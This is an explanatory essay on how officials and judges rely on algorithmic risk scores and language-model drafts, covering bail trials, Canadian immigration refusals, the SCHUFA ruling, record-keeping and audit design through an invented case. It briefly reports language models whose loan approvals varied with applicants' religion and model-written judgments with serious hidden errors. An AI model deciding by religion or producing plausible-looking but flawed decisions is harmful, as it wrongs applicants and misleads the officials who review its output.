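*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) bases its case for human discretion partly on accuracy. A decision may depend on facts, including morally relevant ones, that no training data contain, and a human can override a recommendation when the data are wrong or the case is unusual. People may also see a human's decision as more legitimate. Experiments that test whether judges catch errors can't refute someone who would rather have a human decide even if the decisions are somewhat less accurate.

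Human decisions may also be less individual than this case assumes. Dhami and Ayton (2001), cited in the same paper, found that decision trees with only a few cues could accurately model British bail decisions.

The law protects human judgement. In Canada and England, an official may not "fetter" her discretion, for example by treating a recommendation as binding when the statute leaves the choice to her. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", an authority can often avoid Article 22 by showing that a human really decided.

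### Deciding first, editing or signing

Mira's official could use the system's score of 78 and its draft refusal in three ways. She could read the file and write down her own decision and reasons before opening the output. If she then changed her mind, her first note would show what the software had changed. She could also start from the draft, check it against the file and rewrite what she disagreed with. Or she could sign the draft with little or no change, as American officials did with a chatbot's outputs in a dispute over humanities grants.

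Signing most obviously risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Editing also risks anchoring, where the first answer a person sees pulls her judgement towards it. The two biases need different remedies. More time and a checklist may reduce automation bias, but an official can check every line of a draft and still be anchored. After seeing 78, she may read the whole file carefully and still find Mira's two months without wages more serious than she would have otherwise.

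Deciding first protects the official's initial judgement from both, but it takes as long as working without the system. An authority that bought the system to save time has little reason to require officials to decide first.

### Judges who saw a risk score and judges who did not

The best evidence comes from randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that American courts use soon after an arrest. The score uses a defendant's age and criminal history, and a local formula turns it into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges used the assessment to choose between cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money, and a signature bond, which does not.

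According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and this numbering in effect randomised which ones came with a score. In every case, judges also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and they could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, around 40 per cent of the cases enrolled in the trial. The researchers could calculate the recommendation even where the judge never saw it. Judges who had not seen the recommendation made the recommended choice 69.9 per cent of the time. Seeing it raised agreement to 75.5 per cent, an increase of 5.6 percentage points, plus or minus about 4 points.

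The published counts also show how the changes were distributed.

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

The score affected who got cash bail but hardly changed the overall rate, so a court that monitored only the rate would have concluded that the score had no effect. Of the 173 people who got cash bail after the judge had seen a recommendation for it, about 28, or one in six, would probably not have got it otherwise, though the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to 53.

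It is hard to measure whether the judges decided better, because when a judge sets bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues relied on the randomisation to solve this problem. Apart from chance, both groups contained the same share of people who would have caused no trouble if released without bail. If judges released a smaller share of those people without bail in one group, they must have imposed unnecessary bail on a larger share. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

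Judges' decisions were not significantly more accurate when they saw the score, and there was no sign that judges became better at choosing which recommendations to override. But following the score every time would have led to more unnecessary bail, so the judges' own judgement had some value, though how much depends on how one weighs the errors. For missed court dates, the judges' unaided decisions were clearly preferable to the score alone if an unnecessary bail order counted at least 1.63 times as much as a mistaken release.

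The trial may underestimate how much judges rely on the score, because the same judges decided cases with and without it. They may have learned what it tended to recommend and applied that in cases where they did not see it. The effect also depends on how readily particular judges respond to a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explored this by replacing the trial's judges with simulated ones. The trial's analysis covers only what judges decided, not whether their reasons mentioned the score.

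### Decisions on paper in Utah

A Utah trial of the same score is closer to Mira's situation because the judges worked from files, without a hearing or any input from the defendant or the lawyers. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they looked up and, in a random half of cases, the score.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. Here the judges were much harsher than the recommendations. The published shares imply that judges went against a recommendation to release someone without cash bail 80 per cent of the time when they had not seen it, and 72 per cent of the time when they had. Overall agreement rose from about 42 to 48 per cent, much the same increase as in Dane County. The judges worked from a paper file, and they did not simply approve whatever the software recommended.

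It is harder to say whether the Utah judges overrode the score too often. Among people whose judge had seen a score recommending release, police rearrested 14.8 per cent of those given cash bail and 11.8 per cent of the rest within two years. The judges may have been picking out slightly riskier people, but bail can also change what people do, for instance by keeping them in jail or making them lose a job, so we can't tell from these figures who needed it.

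Imai and colleagues therefore distinguish defendants by what they would do under each decision. Some would stay out of trouble either way, and some would be rearrested either way. Bail prevents others from committing a crime, and leads still others to commit one they otherwise would not have. An override is useful only if bail prevents something, and a score that predicts behaviour after release cannot identify those cases. The researchers found that the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. For many other ways of weighing the harms, the data did not settle whether judges should see it.

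### Overrides for worse reasons

A judge who departs from a recommendation has clearly not just signed it, but her reason for departing may be bad. Kentucky introduced a pretrial score as part of a bail reform meant to release more people. According to research summarised in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges ignored the score's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, racial disparities grew, and the total number of releases did not increase. The paper also describes Virginia judges who sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

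A reader of any one Kentucky decision would have seen a judge exercising independent judgement. They would have to compare many overrides to see the pattern, just as they would have to compare many of the language models' decisions to see that approvals varied with the applicant's religion.

Some judges do override algorithms well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which a subset outperformed the algorithm. These judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult. The sample is small and the evidence only suggestive.

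Laboratory results are consistent with algorithmic advice having a modest influence. In one experiment covered by the review, people changed their predictions after seeing the advice in only 7 per cent of cases. In another, by Green and Chen, advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so they must have rejected some good advice. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) concludes that people often misjudge when to defer and when to override, which leads to both over-reliance and under-reliance. Requiring officials to override a minimum share of recommendations would therefore be a poor remedy for automation bias, because bad overrides would count as much as good ones.

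### From scores to drafts

None of these experiments involved language models writing for judges, although judges have begun to use them that way. *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?* (Hendrickx, 2024) describes an English appeal judge who used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment and a Dutch court that asked it factual questions to calculate damages. But there seems to be no published experiment in which judges or officials decided cases with and without a model's summary or draft.

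The closest study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes a written judgment. Experienced members of the Chamber and judges marked the work. They found "cardinal errors" in the judgments and said the models' work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". They read as examiners, who expect mistakes and have time to look for them, so an official with 40 letters to send before the weekend may miss more. Models have improved since 2025, which should mean fewer errors but could make officials less careful when checking for those that remain.

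Risk scores have a modest effect, but drafts probably influence officials more, although nobody has measured how much more. A judge who disagrees with a score can ignore it without extra work, because she has to write her own reasons anyway. An official who disagrees with a finished letter has to replace it, while agreeing takes one click. A draft also gives arguments for its conclusion, which a score does not.

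### Stock refusals in Canadian immigration

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, promises a full human review, but it sent an immunologist a refusal listing duties that were not hers. Its spokeswoman told The Canadian Press, in a report carried by Global News, that "AI plays no role in decision-making on immigration applications". The department's AI strategy is less absolute. It allows tools to make assessments, recommend options and flag simple, low-risk files for a quick human decision, but not to refuse an application or recommend refusal.

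Some immigration lawyers disagree with this distinction. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence* argues that a tool which automatically approves an applicant's eligibility makes an interim decision before the officer makes the final one. Officers who know that software gives easy cases a positive flag may also read the unflagged files more suspiciously, even though no tool has recommended refusing anyone.

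Lawyers also complain about the reasons themselves. Jacqueline Bonisteel says that five years ago refusals might be brief but gave some sense that an officer had engaged with the evidence, while almost all now contain the same "canned lines". The department refused a visitor visa to one of Nalini Reddy's clients because the client's family ties in Canada suggested she would overstay. Her partner was Canadian, but her children, other family and friends were all in the Philippines.

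Much of the suspicion falls on Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel. According to Meurrens on Immigration's summary of a government affidavit, Chinook shows an officer many applications on one screen and lets her complete administrative steps in batches. One module displays the applicants' details in columns, and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt.

IRCC says that Chinook uses no AI and recommends nothing. Even if this is right, anchoring is still possible, because any suggestion can cause it. Suppose an officer has a vague doubt about an applicant and picks a sentence about weak family ties from the list. The letter would be the same whether she already had that reason and used the sentence to save typing, or settled on that reason because it was on the list.

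Critics also point to the refusal rate for study permits. It rose from 34 per cent in 2018, the year IRCC developed Chinook, to 53 per cent in 2020, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Chinook*. The rise is weak evidence because the pandemic disrupted travel and study in 2020. Officials attribute the similar wording of refusals to standardised procedures.

### How the Federal Court has dealt with Chinook

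Applicants who blame the tool itself have generally lost. Karas and Asadi trace the line of cases. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the Federal Court held that a decision's reasonableness does not depend on whether AI was used. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important.

Applicants who challenge the reasons have done better. In *Safarian*, the judge accepted that officers may use stock wording but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not responded to a detailed study plan. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application.

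Both arguments arose in the Federal Court of Canada's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production workshop until the pandemic halted it. She wanted to study management in Canada so she could run another. The officer could not see why a self-employed person would want to study, and thought bringing her child weakened her ties to Iran, although her husband was staying there. Justice Battista found the refusal unreasonable because the officer had not explained why these doubts outweighed Mehrara's detailed evidence.

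He rejected her complaints about Chinook. Her estimate of how little time the officer had spent on the file rested on untested assumptions. He also refused to drop the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. In his view, applicants don't need it dropped, because reasons that fail to deal with important evidence are enough to show that the officer overlooked it.

This works well against stock refusals, where the lack of engagement is visible. It would work less well against a language model's draft that mentioned the workshop, the degree and the husband in Iran, because the presumption would still apply but the text would no longer contain the omissions that rebut it. Battista left some room for such cases, writing that the department's daily deletion of everything its processing technology generates "may not reflect best practice", especially where the software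 has flagged a risk.

### Has technology filled the court?

About 6,400 immigration cases reached the Federal Court in 2020, in line with the previous decade. The number rose to 9,700 in 2021 and to more than 28,000 in 2025. Over 6,600 cases reached the court in the first quarter of 2026. Some lawyers link the surge in part to automation, arguing that officers spend less time on each file and make more mistakes that end up in court.

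IRCC denies that technology is to blame. It says it has received more applications than there are places and has finalised record numbers of them. More decisions, it says, may lead to more litigation. Bonisteel agrees that higher demand and tighter limits could explain part of the increase. The timing does not clearly favour either side, since Chinook was introduced in 2018 and the surge began about three years later.

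The number of cases cannot settle the dispute, because it would also rise if officers refused many more applications but made mistakes at the same rate. It would be better to compare the share of refusals that judges set aside among files processed with and without a particular tool. Even that comparison would mislead if officers used the tool mainly for certain kinds of application.

Copying and pasting is also enough to produce some errors. Andrew Koltun won a court case for an Afghan refugee whose evidence an officer had not fully examined. The department then reconsidered the case, nominally with a second human review, but the new decision repeated the first one's reasons and its error.

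The court is looking for ways to save time too. According to *Federal Court offers bar, litigants expedited 'no-hearing' judicial review* (Schmitz, 2024), it began offering a simplified procedure for study-permit refusals in 2024. The court decides these cases in writing, without a hearing, which should take five months instead of 14 to 18.

### When the score is itself the decision

EU law offers another way to challenge a human review that changes nothing. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

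The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score, and that the score is itself the automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA produced its score automatically, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

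The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring logic, and the bank could not explain that logic because it did not know it. Under the ruling, such scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Mira could argue that the same applies to her score of 78 if officials sign nearly every refusal the system drafts. Her case differs in that the immigration office runs its own system, so no outside company is withholding the explanation, and a statute may authorise the scoring. She would also have to prove how strongly officials rely on the score, because the SCHUFA ruling depended on a finding of fact about what banks did with low scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

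A high rate of agreement does not prove that officials rely on the recommendations they see. In Utah, when the recommendation was against release without cash bail, judges who saw it followed it about 84 per cent of the time, while judges who had not seen it made the same choice about 85 per cent of the time. Mira's office could run the same comparison by hiding the score and the draft from officials in a random share of files and counting how many of those files they still refused.

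## What must be recorded so that the reasoning can be checked later?

Mira's office could make that comparison only if it had kept the software's output for every file, including those where officials never saw it. Authorities don't always keep it. Canada's immigration department, for example, deletes what its processing technology generates each day.

Such a record could have helped Kémy Adé, the immunologist whose refusal letter listed an electrician's duties. The department said in the letter's AI notice that an officer had verified all the generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to haroldbasset. Her lawyer, Luka Vukelic, could not understand how any human being could have made that decision. "I would love to see what the officer saw," he said, as quoted in Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application*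 (2026). The department reopened the file after he asked for reconsideration, which may help Adé but does not show what the officer saw.

The department's general policy doesn't answer it either. In an earlier briefing, the *Question Period Note*, IRCC said it did not allow tools such as ChatGPT to be used in support of decisions on applications. Either the policy had changed by February 2026, or the department did not regard what happened in Adé's case as support for a decision. Only the records of her file could show what the tool did.

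### A record of Mira's refusal

Someone checking a decision later has to reconstruct what information the official had, what the software did with it and how the official used the result. The table lists eight things the office should keep, with example entries for Mira's case. The entire case is invented, including the technical details.

| Item | Entry in Mira's record |
|---|---|
| Input file | Application form, ten payslips, the new permanent contract and a list of four addresses, exactly as the system received them |
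| Prompt | "Draft a decision letter for this applicant. Refuse if the score is above 70", with the office's letter template |
| Model and version | Scoring model 3.2; the language model's name, supplier and dated version |
| Settings | Refusal threshold of 70; randomness setting of 0.7 |
| Retrieved documents | The statute's income clause; an office guideline that treats a gap of more than six weeks as unstable |
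| Output | Score of 78; the line "irregular income, March and April"; the full draft refusal, which does not mention the contract |
| The official's edits | Shortened the opening and corrected a date |
| Reason for accepting the output | "Checked payslips. No wages in March and April. I agree the income is not stable." |

This record shows several things that the letter does not. The prompt tied the outcome to the score, so the language model was generating reasons for a refusal that the scoring model had already determined. The six-week test came from an office guideline, and the official may never have considered whether it was a good reading of the statute. The system had received the permanent contract, but the draft left it out and the official did not add it. Mira could not have told from the letter whether the contract had gone missing before anyone looked at it.

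The record doesn't show that her addresses raised the score. They appear only in the input file, among dozens of other facts, so an auditor would have to test the system to discover this. The auditor can do that properly only if the office has kept the exact input and the model version.

The last entry is the least reliable, because the official writes it herself and knows that someone may check it. If she can pick the reason from a list, the entry will be no more informative than a stock refusal. Automatic entries can help to test it. For example, a log of when she opened each document would show whether she had opened the payslips before she signed. Fatemah Mehrara could only estimate how little time the Canadian officer had spent on her file. A log would have measured how long the officer had each document open, although an officer can open a document without reading it.

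The office also needs to record the outputs that officials reject. If an official discards a draft refusal and approves the applicant, nobody will appeal, and the draft will be lost unless the office has recorded it. An auditor who later sees only the accepted drafts may wrongly conclude that officials never disagree with the software. If an official asks for five drafts and uses the one that suits her, the office needs to record the other four as well.

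### Why running the system again is not enough

For many risk scores, an authority needn't store outputs as long as it can put the same file through the system again. The scoring model in Mira's case applies fixed arithmetic, so the same version will give the same file a score of 78 every time, and archiving the model costs little.

Language models usually work differently. They write a word or part of a word at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and the program picks one at random in line with those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the likeliest continuation. Suppose Mira's draft has 50 points at which the model gives one wording a 90 per cent chance and another 10 per cent, and suppose for simplicity that these choices do not affect each other. Two runs will agree at any one point with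 a probability of

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

and at all 50 points with a probability of 0.82⁵⁰, or about 1 in 20,000.

Most differences in wording are harmless, but the outcome can vary too. Zeynab Ziaie, a Toronto immigration lawyer, said of Adé's case that the same prompt could produce a refusal letter or an acceptance. Suppose a model chooses the outcome itself and would refuse a certain applicant in seven runs out of ten. If the authority reran her file and got an approval, that would not show it had lied about the original refusal, because three runs in ten end in approval. A second refusal would not confirm its account either. Running the file a hundred times would reveal the seven-in-ten tendency, which matters to the applicant because it means her refusal was partly due to chance, but only the stored output can show what the official read.

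Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness by making the program always choose the most likely next word, but the output can still vary between runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds them. That order can change with the number of other requests the hardware is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program chooses, and the rest of the text may then change too.

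Suppliers cause larger differences when they update a model under the same product name or withdraw it. A decision made in 2026 may reach a court in 2028, when nobody outside the supplier can run the model that drafted it. Tools that search the internet, like the one Judge Wingate's law clerk used in Mississippi, are even harder to rerun because the web changes too. It now contains many news reports about the invented plaintiffs, which were not there when the clerk entered the prompt.

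The stored output also has to be safe from later changes. Wingate's court, for instance, replaced his faulty order with a corrected version under the old date. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, can expose such a replacement because altering even a single comma produces a different string. If the office sends the hash of each record to an outside body on the day of the decision, anyone can later check whether the record is still the same. The hash does not show that the record was complete or honest when the office made it.

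### What the rules require

Four governments require documentation of AI systems, but most of it describes the system rather than what it did in a particular case.

| Rule | Who must comply | Does it reach the single decision? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Partly, through automatic logs |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Yes for the system's output, less clearly for what the official did with it |
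| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other public bodies | No, it asks for one record per tool |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Not as a record, though agencies must offer human review or appeal |

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that help authorities examine residence-permit applications as high-risk. A supplier can exempt a system on the high-risk list by concluding that it poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as Mira's does. The supplier must document the system's purpose, design, data and testing, and build it to log events automatically. The authority using the system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

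The Act is less specific about what the logs must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For other high-risk systems, it requires logs to record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system is working. A log showing when the system processed Mira's file and whether it malfunctioned might satisfy that wording without including her score or the draft letter.

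Six months is also short. If a European case took as long as an ordinary Canadian study-permit review, the office could lawfully delete its logs before the hearing, unless another law required it to keep them.

The provisions on human oversight do not require anyone to record why they accepted a particular output. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The authority must assign oversight to people with the right training and powers.

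These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like Mira's and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. Departments must document the decisions of such systems and make sure that the data the systems use and generate can be traced. Suppliers of proprietary software must give the government every released version, and the government keeps the right to test those versions for an audit or a court case.

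These rules would preserve Mira's scoring model and her score of 78. They work less well for language models, because a supplier that runs its model on its own servers is unlikely to give a government department a copy. The department would have to rely on its right to test the model, which is of little use once the supplier has retired it.

A record of the system's decision also doesn't show what the official did with it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also record human overrides and use them to find problems. This would help an auditor see where officials distrust a system. But Mira's official agreed with the software, and the proposal would not require departments to record why an official agreed.

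According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers a system if it makes or supports decisions that may affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The Directive excludes systems in test environments, so a department might also describe its use of generative AI as an experiment. But a tool that summarises real applications for the officers who decide them would seem to be covered, whatever the department calls it. The Button Newsletter gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for older systems, so departments have had time to adapt.

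The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government departments to publish a description of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The description covers who is responsible for the tool, how it works, what data it uses and how people oversee it. If Mira lived in Britain, she might learn that the immigration office scores applications, so she would at least know what to ask for, but she would not learn her own score.

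In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI to test it in advance, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI systems. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers the purchase of AI.

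AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency can therefore argue that the official's judgement was the principal basis and that the safeguards do not apply, much as European authorities rely on the word "solely" in the GDPR. An outsider will find it hard to prove the agency wrong without a record of what the official saw and changed.

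### The note that comes with a Canadian refusal

Canadian applicants receive one part of the record without asking for it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada began sending decision notes, written by the officer who made the final decision, with most temporary-residence refusals on 29 July 2025 and with most permanent-residence refusals on 26 May 2026, three months too late for Adé. The practice does not cover applications on humanitarian and compassionate grounds or electronic travel authorisations.

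The department may remove parts of a note to protect private, secure or otherwise sensitive information. For this reason, it advises people who go to the Federal Court to state that they have not received the reasons for the refusal, even if they have the note. The court can then request the complete reasons under its Rule 9 and check whether anything was missing. An applicant who said they had received the reasons might never discover that the department had removed a passage.

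The notes are useful because officers often explain more in them than in the letter. But they give the officer's reasons and omit what the software showed her. In Mira's record, a note would help fill the last row of the table and leave the other seven blank.

The Federal Court accepted this in *Mehrara*. Karas and Asadi explain that the judge did not think the court needed the material Chinook had generated. He had a reservation about cases in which the software has flagged a risk, which makes sense because an officer who has seen the flag may write a note that deals with all the evidence but never mentions the flag.

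### Hendrickx's proposal for judges

Most of these rules do not apply to judges, since the Canadian Directive and the American memoranda bind only the executive. The EU's AI Act does cover some AI systems used in courts. It also requires people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A judge who checks and signs a judgment will normally meet both conditions and so be exempt.

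Hendrickx concludes that existing law does not adequately protect the duty to give reasons when judges use AI. She proposes extending that duty in two ways.

Judges would have to describe how they used the tool. They would name the system and its version, list its known weaknesses, and explain why they used it and at what stage of the case. They would disclose the prompts, mark the passages that rest on AI output, and describe how they checked those passages. They would also state whether the tool had changed their initial view of the case and whether they had been trained to use it.

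Judges would also have to explain how the tool works, at least in general terms. This might cover its design, its training data and how well it performs. Where necessary, they would explain the particular output too.

Hendrickx's proposal would require a judge to be accurate about the software, but not to disclose what actually persuaded her. Legal scholars have long argued about whether a judge may justify a result with reasons that did not motivate her, and the proposal takes no position on that question.

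To record whether an AI tool changed her view, a judge has to know what she would have thought without it. If she wrote down a provisional view before opening the tool, she can compare it with her final one; otherwise she is guessing. Hendrickx recognises this difficulty and adds that, according to research, counterfactual explanations do little to change people's choices, so requiring them may add work without making judges more critical.

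Hendrickx's other doubts are mostly practical. Writing all this down takes time, and saving time is the main reason for using AI. Few judges have the technical training to explain a language model, and the explanations software can generate for them are only approximations. The parties may not benefit much either. She asks whether an 80-page judgment is better than a 20-page one, and cites research showing that people who get too much information overlook the important parts.

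More reasons also give parties more to appeal against. In Brazil and Mexico, for example, parties often appeal only because they disagree with the reasoning. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, advised against giving reasons at all, because the judgment would probably be right but the reasons would certainly be wrong. Finally, the proposal could shift responsibility from the companies that build these systems to the judges who use them.

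Recording a judge's prompts can also conflict with the secrecy of deliberation. Many legal systems protect judges' notes and discussions so that judges can try out ideas freely, and a prompt can reveal a good deal about a judge's thinking. If a judge asks a model for the best argument for dismissing a claim and then allows the claim, the losing side will want to know why she rejected that argument.

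Many of these objections apply to publishing the information, not to keeping it. Software can save every prompt and output automatically, with almost no work for the judge. The court could then publish a short statement that she used AI and keep the full record under seal in case an appeal court needed it. Hendrickx discusses a related idea from Cobbe and colleagues, who prefer thorough records of the whole process to explanations of the model. Keeping such records looks more workable than asking judges to write technical explanations, and it would produce better evidence because a saved prompt does not depend on anyone's memory. Hendrickx leaves open whether the duty to give reasons should change.

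### What courts now ask of judges, and one judge's disclosure

Official guidance to judges on disclosing AI use varies widely. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's body on the efficiency of justice, recommends that judges state explicitly whether generative AI contributed to the content or analysis of a decision. UNESCO's guidelines are the most demanding of those Hendrickx reviews, and ask judges to mark AI-generated passages with quotation marks or citations. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, avoids the issue by telling litigants that it does not currently use AI to make decisions or prepare reasons, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. European practice may become more uniform, because the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE) is preparing an opinion on AI in judicial decisions. Its *Compilation of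 responses to the questionnaire* (2026) contains the national answers collected for that opinion.

The British tax judge Christopher McNall voluntarily disclosed his use of AI in eight paragraphs at the end of his First-tier Tribunal decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). He had granted part of the taxpayers' request for more documents from HMRC, the tax authority, in 11 appeals over about £15 million in capital gains tax. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described the decision as apparently the first of its kind published by a judge in the UK.

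McNall had used AI mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with the tool. He wrote that he had weighed the arguments entirely himself. He thought the case well suited to AI because it raised a narrow procedural question on written submissions, with no witnesses whose honesty he had to judge. He also referred to the judiciary's guidance of April 2025, under which judges were to use a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

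McNall may not have had to disclose any of this. Hendrickx reads the British guidance as requiring judges to reveal their use of generative AI. McNall's position was that judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work, but he wrote that it seemed appropriate to do so in this case. Another judge under the same guidance could reasonably have disclosed nothing.

His statement covers several items on Hendrickx's list, including what he used AI for, why he used it and the fact that he checked the results. It doesn't include the prompts, the summaries, the model version or how he checked the results. The word "principally" also leaves room for other uses he did not describe.

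The parties could still check some of McNall's work, because his decision set out each side's arguments and they could compare his account with what they had submitted. If he had left out one of their points, however, they would need to see the summary to tell whether it had dropped the point or he had read it and thought it unimportant.

In the same decision, McNall ordered HMRC to state when it had last held documents that it might have lost, and what had happened to them. He pointed out that an assertion in HMRC's written submissions was not evidence. The taxpayers, however, have only his word that his own summaries are accurate.

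## How is the reasoning of a system in use audited?

Once an office keeps proper records, an auditor can read them, run real files through the system again with small changes, and compare what the software produced with what officials signed. Most of the methods come from the experiments on models and judges described earlier. Suppose Mira's immigration office asks an auditor to examine the system that scored her application and drafted her refusal.

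### Choosing the factors and the files

The auditor should start with the statute, before she sees any results. With the office's lawyers, she lists the factors that officials must consider, such as income and contracts, and those they must not consider, such as religion. Some factors will be disputed. The statute does not mention addresses, but the office might argue that people who move frequently tend to have unstable incomes. The office should take a position on disputed factors before testing, because once a test shows that addresses raise the score, it will have a strong incentive to call them relevant. The auditor should also ask experienced caseworkers, or a language model, to propose factors for the lists.

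Next she draws files at random from everything the system has processed, including approvals and drafts that officials rejected. Real files are better than invented ones, which can contain oddities like the janitor with an income of $156,564. But the sample covers only past applicants and one version of the system, so the results may no longer hold if the supplier updates the model or different people start applying.

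### Testing the software

She then changes one factor at a time and compares the outputs, as in the religion test on loan applications. She also makes edits that should not matter, such as a different street name, to see how often the output changes by chance. These comparisons show how much a factor changes the output on average, but not what officials did with the output. Some factors are also hard to change alone. If she changes an applicant's nationality but not their school history, the mismatch itself may change the output.

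To test the model's rationale, she changes the facts it cites one at a time and checks whether the model still refuses. Replacing a fact is safer than deleting it, because an application without payslips looks suspicious in itself. If the model still refuses, the changed fact was not necessary, but it may still have been one of several sufficient grounds, as in the public-housing case. She should therefore also change all the cited facts together. If the model refuses even then, something the rationale left out was enough for a refusal.

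### Testing what officials do with it

The auditor uses the original records to examine the human part of the decision, because rerunning the system may produce a different draft. She compares the stored output, the draft and the issued letter, and counts how often officials changed the outcome, corrected a fact or added their own reason. A high share of unchanged drafts might mean that officials don't check them, or that the drafts are good. She can partly distinguish these explanations by checking a sample of the unchanged letters against the full files.

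An auditor who uses software to check the letter still has to compare it with the original documents. British immigration judges may already use Microsoft's Copilot to check a decision against summaries of the evidence and identify omissions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. If the summary omits Mira's permanent contract, a decision that ignores the contract will pass that check.

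The office should also hide the score and the draft from officials in a random share of files, as the American bail trials did with the risk score. Comparing decisions in those files with the rest gives an estimate of the software's average effect, which rerunning the model cannot provide. As in Dane County, the estimate may be too low if officials have learned what the system tends to recommend.

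Finally, she reports every error rate with a range. If 12 of 200 sampled letters misstate a fact, the sample's error rate is 6 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 10 per cent. She should also report errors that hurt applicants separately from those that helped them, because the two can cancel out in an average.

### How many files the test needs

Suppose she wants to be able to detect an effect as large as the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion, a shift of 3.7 percentage points in approvals. Their published result implies that the decision flipped, in one direction or the other, in about 14 per cent of pairs. Call the share of pairs that flip *f* and the shift *d*. The number of pairs she needs is approximately

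*n* = 7.85 × *f* / *d*²

The 7.85 comes from two choices. She accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the factor has no effect (the significance level), and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of this size (the power). Standard tables give 1.96 and 0.84 for these, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. The formula gives 803 pairs with *f* = 0.14 and *d* = 0.037, and 815 with less rounded inputs, so she should plan for about 810.

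The number changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Plan | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 3.7-point shift, 14% of pairs flip | 810 |
| The same, but only 7% flip | 405 |
| The same as the first row, with 90% power | 1,080 |
| The same as the first row, testing 50 factors | 1,760 |
| Half the shift, 14% flip | 3,240 |

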